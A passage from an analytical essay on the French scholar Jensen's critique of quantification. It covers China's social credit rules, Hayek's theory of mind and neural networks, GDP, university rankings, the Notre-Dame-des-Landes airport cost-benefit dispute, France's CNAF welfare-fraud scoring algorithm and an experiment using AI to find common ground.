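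The official rules have since become more restrictive. The guidelines *关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025) came from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. Local authorities may still evaluate individuals, but only as a reference for giving incentives, and they may not use private information or information unrelated to credit. Any penalty that takes away rights or adds duties needs a basis in law. Local legislation counts, so a city doesn't always need a national statute. The fieldwork in Meritown ended in 2022, so it can't show whether practice there has changed.

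Chinese citizens and companies can also apply to repair their records. The current national rules on credit repair, *信用修复管理办法*, took effect in April 2026. Once someone has corrected the breach, the authorities must stop publishing and sharing the record and lift the related penalties. They keep the record but change its status from "unrepaired" to "repaired", according to *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily.

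Jensen's idea of a centre fits companies best. The guidelines make a national platform the main hub for credit data and instruct agencies to share by default. Xinhua's *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025) reported that the platform held more than 80.7 billion records on 180 million businesses by April 2025, which is roughly 450 per business. The law firm CMS reported in April 2026 that companies still had separate ratings for matters such as tax and customs, with no overall score. The firm expected one eventually, because the State Council had just published a plan for a unified evaluation system.

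The example supports Jensen's claim that scoring can give officials power over legal behaviour, as it did in Meritown. But it doesn't support the idea of one system taming a whole population, or his suggestion that taming would improve predictions.

### An economist's theory of the brain

Officials in Meritown had to write down what they wanted from people. In *Deep earnings*, Jensen turns to markets, which can steer people without anyone giving an order.

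Jensen's book began when he read Rosenblatt's 1958 article on the Perceptron and was surprised to find that Rosenblatt cited Hayek as a major source of inspiration. Jensen knew Hayek for his extreme hostility to any interference with markets. But Rosenblatt had been impressed by *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek's psychology book, which doesn't discuss economics.

Jensen explains the connection in the 2020 slides. Around 1940, economists were debating whether a planned socialist economy could outperform a market one. Hayek wanted to rebuild economics on a better account of what individuals can know, and later wrote that his concern with social theory had forced him to re-examine his ideas about psychology.

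In Hayek's theory, the brain strengthens the connections between neurons that are active at the same time. When people cut themselves, they see the knife and feel the pain together, so their brains link the two and they are more careful next time. Each brain gradually builds a map of the world from such links. People have different experiences, so their maps are similar but not identical. Much of this knowledge is tacit, like a baker's sense of when dough is ready, and people can't put it into words.

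In Jensen's reconstruction, Hayek argues that central planning can't work because a planner needs explicit knowledge, while the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people who can't state most of it. Market prices let these people coordinate without anyone understanding the whole economy. Nobody designed the rules of the market. They spread because the groups that followed them prospered and grew. In Hayek's view, this gives them more legitimacy than rules made by a government, even a democratic one. Jensen connects this claim to Hayek's defence of Pinochet's coup, in which Hayek told a Chilean newspaper that he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism.

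### The neuron and the baker

Jensen compares a neuron with a person in a market. He uses the term "bubble" for the neighbours that send signals to a neuron, together with their weights. The neuron responds only to its bubble, but training has adjusted the weights so that its response serves the whole network's objective function.

Prices form a similar bubble around a person. Suppose a loaf sells for €2 and costs a baker €0.40 in flour, €0.30 in electricity and €0.90 in labour. The total is €1.60, so the baker bakes. If electricity rises to €0.80 a loaf, the total is €2.10 and the baker stops. The price alone makes the baker save electricity, which others now need more. The baker doesn't need to know whether a power station failed or a distant factory opened.

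Neither the neuron nor the baker chose the aim their behaviour serves. Jensen objects that Hayek's scheme lets people use their knowledge *in* society but not knowledge *about* society, which they would need to change it. He cites the philosopher Michel Foucault, who thought neoliberalism makes individuals "eminently governable" because they respond systematically to changes in their surroundings. This is close to Jensen's complaint about modelled residents, except that here the market, rather than a planner, is supposed to be the best guide.

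Jensen notes limits to the comparison between neural networks and markets. Neural networks usually learn first and predict afterwards, while prices change constantly. A network learns from outside material such as photographs, whereas prices come from the desires and bargaining power of the people inside the market. Prices also leave out costs such as pollution. Unlike neurons, people in a market can campaign to change prices, as a baker might for cheaper electricity.

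### What he accepts and what he rejects

Jensen calls Hayek's point that knowledge is dispersed a very good critique of central planning and of standard mathematical economics. He sees the same strength in neural networks. Programmers once tried to define a cat by its ears, legs and whiskers, but a cat without whiskers is still a cat. A network does better because nobody has to decide in advance which features matter.

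Jensen also accepts that markets can bring out private information. In an auction devised by the economist William Vickrey, buyers submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth €100 to a collector and the best rival bid is €80, the collector pays €80 with any higher bid. Bidding below €100 therefore saves nothing and might lose the painting, while bidding above €100 might mean paying more than it is worth, so the collector does best to bid exactly €100. But someone designed the rules to encourage honest bids. Other designs, such as a price that falls until someone buys, serve other purposes and produce different prices, so Jensen doesn't regard markets as spontaneous.

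Jensen rejects Hayek's conclusion that markets are better than any deliberate alternative. Economists can prove that prices make efficient use of private information only if they write that information into their equations. If they could do this for a real economy, a planner could use the information too. Jensen acknowledges that the same obstacle prevents anyone from proving that another system is better, so the only way to choose is to compare how actual economies perform.

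Jensen does not accept the argument from evolution either. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek advised policymakers to act like gardeners, who provide the right environment and let plants grow. Jensen replies that different plants need different soils and climates, while Hayek prescribes the market in every case. Evolution has also produced an enormous variety of living things rather than a single best one.

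### Does the ancestry matter?

The cover of *Deep earnings* asks whether the father of neoliberalism inspired artificial intelligence, but the book's first chapter gives a more complicated history. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had suggested that an animal learns to avoid an electric fence because repeated shocks strengthen certain connections in its brain. Rosenblatt also had biological reasons for his design, since the wiring of brains varies a great deal and no outside engineer sets it.

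Rosenblatt credited both Hayek and the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who published a similar theory of learning in 1949. In *Models, Markets, and Artificial Intelligence*, Halpern (2025) argues that Hayek took the idea directly from Hebb. This probably overstates Hebb's influence, because Hayek had first sketched his theory as a student in 1920.

In *How to Make a Class*, Pasquinelli (2021) gives Hayek a larger role, crediting him with the first systematic treatise on what became artificial neural networks. But Pasquinelli traces Hayek's theory of the mind back to his economics, and concludes that Hayek used the psychology to support an ideological view of the market. If this is right, the way brains work gives no independent support to free markets. Hayek's 1920 manuscript complicates this account, because he wrote it long before he joined the debate about planning.

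Halpern's broader claim is easier to defend. She thinks the neural network became a model of both mind and market, which made government intervention look unnatural and human institutions look like products of evolution. In an earlier article, *The Future will not be Calculated*, she treats Hayek, Hebb and Rosenblatt as symptoms of a wider change in ideas about reason and freedom. That would explain the resemblance without implying that neural networks are neoliberal.

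People with similar ideas about knowledge have also supported opposite policies. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer shared several of Hayek's assumptions about the limits of what anyone can know, although neither had much influence on the other. In the early 1970s, Beer helped Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile build a system for managing nationalised industry, until Pinochet's coup ended the project.

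Training further weakens the comparison between neural networks and markets. One organisation usually gathers the data, chooses the objective function and adjusts all the weights to optimise it, whereas a market has no such trainer. In this respect a network looks more like a planned economy whose planner can absorb knowledge that nobody can write down, which Hayek thought a centre could never have.

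In 2020 Jensen mentioned that governments might use the need to limit pollution to justify tighter control through AI, and in 2022 he wrote that totalitarian states could use AI to centralise further. He added that the problem was politics, not digital technology, which is in some tension with his book's subtitle, "neoliberalism at the heart of neural networks". This position is more convincing than the one the subtitle implies, and it let him ask whether democratic planners could use the same tools.

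## What does he want instead of decisions made by numbers?

Jensen wants to keep many indicators but change how people use them. He told CNRS News in 2018 that his test is whether an indicator replaces the whole evaluation or enriches it and helps people to discuss, so the same indicator can pass or fail depending on its use.

In *Your Life in Numbers*, Jensen (2021) writes that the management of the CNRS, his employer, is periodically tempted to award promotions by counting how often other scientists cite each researcher's articles. This would be quicker than having colleagues read the work, and it would stop them from favouring their friends. But it would ignore teaching and patents, and researchers could raise their scores by agreeing to cite each other.

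Citation counts are more useful when a committee makes the final decision. One senior scientist tried to promote a friend who supposedly had a huge international influence, until the other members checked and found that nobody cited him. Another candidate had an impressive number of articles and citations because he ran a large instrument and put his name on the work of everyone who used it. The committee marked him down despite his numbers. Its members could judge when to rely on the numbers because they also knew something about the research.

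### GDP and the thermometer

Jensen compares GDP with temperature to show what a number needs before people can treat it as objective. Early thermometers agreed at 0 °C and 100 °C but not in between. When a mercury thermometer showed 50, an alcohol thermometer showed 44 and a water thermometer showed 26. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found that even thermometers with the same liquid could differ by several degrees, because the glass expands too. Air expands so much more than glass that air thermometers from different makers agreed. Lord Kelvin then defined a scale that depends on no particular substance.

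Efforts to measure temperature succeeded because of thermal equilibrium, which brings a thermometer left in contact with an object to the same temperature as the object. GDP has no comparable physical basis. After the crash of 1929, the economist Simon Kuznets set out to measure the whole activity of the American economy by adding up different goods at their market prices, but many activities have no price. Suppose a lawyer spends two hours cooking for the family. The meal is worth €30 at a housekeeper's wage of €15 an hour, or €160 at the €80 an hour the lawyer could have earned by working. Statisticians avoid this choice by leaving out unpaid housework, which Jensen puts at about a third of GDP, but they do count the economic activity that pollution and road accidents generate.

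Jensen wants indexes other than GDP that take account of inequality and the depletion of resources. Their designers would face the same difficulty as Kuznets, because someone has to decide how much inequality outweighs a given rise in income. Jensen also quotes an economist friend who defends GDP on the grounds that everyone knows it is a poor measure of wealth, but its fixed definition allows comparisons between countries and years. He calls this "weak objectivity".

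He is more cautious about combining measurements when he discusses "perceived temperature", the figure that weather services give for how hot or cold it feels. One influential group calculated it for a virtual man, Michael, who is 35, weighs 75 kg and wears a tie in winter. Real people differ so much that Jensen would rather tell them the temperature and the wind and let them judge. The equivalent for the economy would be to publish separate figures for income, inequality and resource use.

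### Rankings and targets

The Shanghai ranking of universities adds up six scores. Nobel prizes won by former students count for 10%, and prizes won by staff for 20%. Highly cited work, articles in *Nature* or *Science*, and articles in international journals each count for another 20%. Only the remaining 10% depends on results per researcher, so large institutions do well whatever the quality of their teaching. If the ranking used only the score per researcher, the École normale supérieure in Paris would rise from 69th to 4th. In 2011 France's higher education minister celebrated the prospect of four groups of universities entering the top 50. Universities can achieve this by pooling their prizes and articles, without changing their research or teaching.

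Rankings can also create the differences they are supposed to measure. The most visible universities attract the best students, which makes them even more visible. A league table can therefore draw institutions into the general competition that Jensen associates with the neoliberal state, even if none of them wanted to compete on those terms.

He is most critical of numerical targets for individuals. A French police officer explained to *Le Monde* in 2003 that arresting three young people with a joint counted as three offences, three people in custody and three solved cases. A difficult trafficking investigation counted as one, so the officer's superiors preferred the cannabis arrests. Jensen cites the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. He adds that such targets damage people's motives, such as researchers' desire to improve knowledge rather than collect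 citations. His examples show how targets go wrong, but he does not compare them with cases where a target improved a neglected service.

### An airport on trial

Jensen also has a historical argument in favour of numbers. Following the historian Theodore Porter, he traces social indicators to public distrust of experts. French state engineers were trusted enough to settle matters in informal discussions. American engineers were not, and when they faced fierce controversies over dams from the 1940s, they defended themselves by adopting standard rules for calculating costs and benefits. Outsiders can check a published calculation, whereas an expert who gives no figures is hard to contradict.

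Jensen's main example is the plan for a new airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, near Nantes, to replace the existing one. The official case for it, published in 2006, relied on the time travellers would save. Analysts multiply the number of passengers by the hours each saves and by the value of an hour. If a million passengers each save an hour worth €10, the benefit is €10 million. Doubling the value of an hour doubles the calculated benefit, even though the time saved stays the same.

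Elected officials who doubted the project commissioned a counter-expertise, a second assessment to check the official one, from the Dutch consultancy CE Delft. In *Review of the Social Cost-Benefit Analysis of Grand Ouest Airport*, Brinke and Faber (2011) recalculated the official results and compared the project with improving the old airport. The table gives their main results in millions of euros. The net benefit also includes smaller items such as noise and lost farmland.

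| Option | Time saved | Public construction costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New airport, official calculation | 911 | −330 | 514 |
| New airport, recalculated | 317 | −304 | −184 |
| New airport, higher construction costs | 317 | −757 | −707 |
| Old airport, improved | 297 | −93 | 106 |
| Old airport, improved, with a new runway | 297 | −134 | 65 |

Time savings account for about 85% of the difference between the first two rows. Brinke and Faber expected fewer passengers, partly because oil prices had risen and airlines would soon have to pay for their carbon emissions. They also found that the official value of an hour saved was far above the value recommended in France. And they doubted that the old airport was nearly full, since airlines could carry more passengers on the same number of flights by using larger aircraft.

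Jensen is careless with the official figures. In 2018 he described the result as a profit of €900 million, but the official figure of €911 million was only the value of the time saved in the middle one of three scenarios. The official net benefit ranged from a loss of €101 million to a gain of €974 million. He also leaves out the objection to the value of an hour, though that objection most clearly illustrates his own point that analysts have to agree on a value before they can measure anything.

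The counter-expertise had weaknesses too. Opponents of the project had paid for the work, and its estimates of construction costs for the old airport were very rough. Brinke and Faber concluded that there was a strong case for a full study of all the options. The calculation was also less open than Jensen implies. According to CE Delft's *Further Analysis of the SCBA of NDDL Airport*, the study behind the official figures was unavailable in 2011, so the consultants could show that the results were flawed but not why. The officials obtained some of the documents only later.

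The second opinion entered the official debate but did not settle the matter. A later government report, available on the state website Vie publique, has a section on this opinion. In April 2016 three state engineers recommended either enlarging the old airport or scaling down the new one. The legal scholar Chevallier recounts that voters in the area were nevertheless asked that June only whether they were for or against the move, and he concludes that political logic had prevailed over expertise. A majority voted in favour, but the prime minister abandoned the project on 17 January 2018, ten years after the state had declared it to be in the public interest, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Conséquences financières de l'abandon du projet d'aéroport à Notre-Dame-des-Landes* (2018). Environmental protest was among the reasons.

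The published figure gave opponents something to attack, as Jensen says, but they also needed money for consultants and access to the underlying study. He recognises the need for money, since he admits that only experts can judge the assumptions behind an index and wants associations to be able to afford their own.

### Maps, descriptions and a choir

Jensen also wants people to help produce others' descriptions of them. In his 2022 lecture, he presented EducMap, a map of education research, as an example of participatory modelling. He and education researchers in Lyon collected 55,000 articles and linked any two that shared at least three references. They then used an algorithm to find clusters with many internal links and few external ones, and experts helped name the clusters. The map showed that education research, unlike economics, is not a single discipline. Work on learning forms a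 tight cluster, while much of the sociology of education belongs with the rest of sociology.

The map does not rank anyone, and people who know the field can say whether a cluster makes sense. But the participants were researchers describing their own profession, with little at stake. If a ministry used the map to divide funding, researchers would have reasons to dispute the clusters and to change which articles they cite.

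In the same lecture, Jensen said that a thorough description in words is often the best way to convey a specific situation. His 2019 paper suggests why. A segregation index gives the same number for everyone in a neighbourhood, although a teenager at the local school, an adult who works far away and a pensioner who stays at home all day may experience its segregation quite differently.

Jensen uses the leaderless choir to illustrate how people with such different views can still act together. He argues that the choir as a whole is "smaller" than its singers, because the annotated score contains only a little of what each of them knows and wants. The singers gain from this simplification, since none of them could produce the music alone. On this view, a good public indicator would resemble the score. It would be a limited standard that people have agreed on for a shared purpose and can rewrite.

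Dewey, on whom Jensen relies for his view of individuals, argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that governments should treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them in light of their consequences. Jensen comes close to this idea when he quotes Stafford Beer, the cybernetician who worked for Allende's government, on plans that should "continuously abort, and be recast". He also wants people to have the means to object to the numbers that describe them, as atoms can "object" when an experiment refutes a physicist's hypothesis.

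Jensen offers conditions for good discussion more than a theory of deliberation. He does not say who should take part, how a group should decide when it still disagrees, or whom the decision binds. A singer who loses the argument about studio recordings can leave the choir more easily than someone who lives beside a planned runway can move away. His paper cites the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. She found that the lasting arrangements had rules about membership, monitoring and penalties, and Jensen's proposal needs similar rules.

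### Planning without a planner?

In 2022, Jensen blamed politics rather than digital technology, meaning that society lacked a collective project to deal with inequality and the ecological catastrophe. He only asked whether AI might have an untapped potential for emancipation as a planning tool. His slides include two much more assertive theses, but these come from a manifesto for an "accelerationist" politics that Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published in 2013. They urged the left to speed up technological development and use it to win social conflicts. In the two theses, they describe quantification as a tool to use as effectively as possible and call for post-capitalist planning.

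He had already made a case for planning in *Your Life in Numbers*. Prices leave out costs such as pollution and compress complicated preferences into one number. Companies have found ways around the second problem. According to Jensen, Amazon and Walmart process thousands of times more data on products than Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, ever did. Passengers on the ride-sharing service BlaBlaCar can choose a driver by how talkative they want the journey to be. Jensen wants public authorities to use such methods for common goals, with priorities that citizens set democratically and keep revising.

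Planning is hard to reconcile with his distrust of centres. A planner who has to keep a country within its emission limits must collect data from everywhere and act on people at a distance, which is how he says centres gain power. His answer is to let individuals hold their own data and decide who may use it. He mentions a computer hobbyist who in 1975 imagined a program that would list what was in the kitchen and work out what was missing for a lemon pie. Such a program could help a household without sending any data to a ministry. But a planner would most need data from heavy polluters, who would have the strongest reasons to withhold it.

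Continuous revision fits better with Jensen's doubts about prediction, because a planner who can correct mistakes quickly depends less on forecasts. For example, a retailer that runs out of a product can order more within days. Ecological planning still needs some long-term forecasts, because a country that builds the wrong power stations is left with them for decades.

Jensen's historical evidence is also selective. He says that central planning in communist China, along with health coverage and literacy, lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, but most of the fall in Chinese poverty came after market reforms began in 1978. He mentions the failure of forced collectivisation in Tanzania but not the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions.

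### A suspicion score for families

A current French dispute, which Jensen does not discuss, is a harder test of his proposal than a choir. The national family-benefits fund, CNAF, uses an algorithm to help choose which households to investigate. The algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores a month, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). A low income, unemployment or receipt of the minimum income benefit raises the score. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, is among the organisations challenging the system in court.

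CNAF (2026) describes the algorithm as a decision aid that helps inspectors concentrate on the riskiest files. By this account it passes Jensen's test, because the score starts an investigation and a person carries it out. But the investigation is already a burden for the household, and the score has largely replaced human judgement about who should bear it. Whether the algorithm replaces or enriches judgement therefore depends on whether one looks at the choice of households or at the investigation itself.

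Accuracy would not settle the dispute. People on means-tested benefits have to report changes in their income, so they may well make more mistakes than others. Even a perfectly accurate score could therefore send most inspectors to the poorest households. Whether that is fair depends on what the checks are for and how inspectors treat honest mistakes. Jensen's other question, about where indicators lead us, is more useful here than his main test.

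Getting rid of the score would not remove bias either. The fund also opens investigations when staff, partner organisations or third parties report suspicions, and these reports can reflect prejudice or a grudge. People can also be inconsistent and less accurate than algorithms, as the studies of reoffending found. Random checks would spread the burden evenly, but if the score works at all, they would miss more errors for the same number of inspectors. CNAF reported 29.2 million checks and more than €508.8 million of detected fraud in 2025, but these totals combine the results of the score with those of other methods.

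Fifteen organisations took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, on grounds of data protection and discrimination. Ten more joined in January 2026, and the coalition wants the court to ban the algorithm. France's human rights ombudsperson sent the court an opinion in October 2025 that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirmed serious discrimination. The group also obtained an internal study from 2025 in which, it says, the fund acknowledged discriminatory effects. It wanted the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice and expected a public hearing in spring 2026.

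Meanwhile the fund, CNAF, replaced the model in January 2026 with a new version, which it published. It also set up an ethics committee made up of associations of benefit recipients, outside experts and its own representatives. This is close to what Jensen recommends, although a committee inside an institution is not an independent second assessment. But in a court filing in February 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) reported that it had asked on 28 January for the 2018 model, the one in use when the decision it was challenging was made, and had not yet received a reply. The opponents of the airport had faced a similar obstacle, since they could see the result but not the study behind it.

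Citizens could publicly discuss the rules behind the scores, such as which data the fund may use and how many checks it may direct at one group. Deliberation is too slow to cover each of 13 million monthly scores, but a decision about the rules would apply to every later score.

### Using AI to find common ground

AI might also speed up discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested this in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which was published after the texts in which Jensen discusses models and AI. Participants in small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system chose the draft with the best overall predicted ranking, the participants criticised it, and the language model revised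 it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

The human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the result does not show that the system would outperform a professional mediator. The system also could not check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Its designers chose an objective function that rewarded statements many participants would endorse, and a statement can win broad support by avoiding the hardest question. The system contains a small model of each participant, but the participants can see the draft and reject it, unlike the residents in Schelling's city. The participants did not have to divide a budget or decide whether to approve a runway, so the experiment measured agreement on a text, not whether people would accept the resulting decision.
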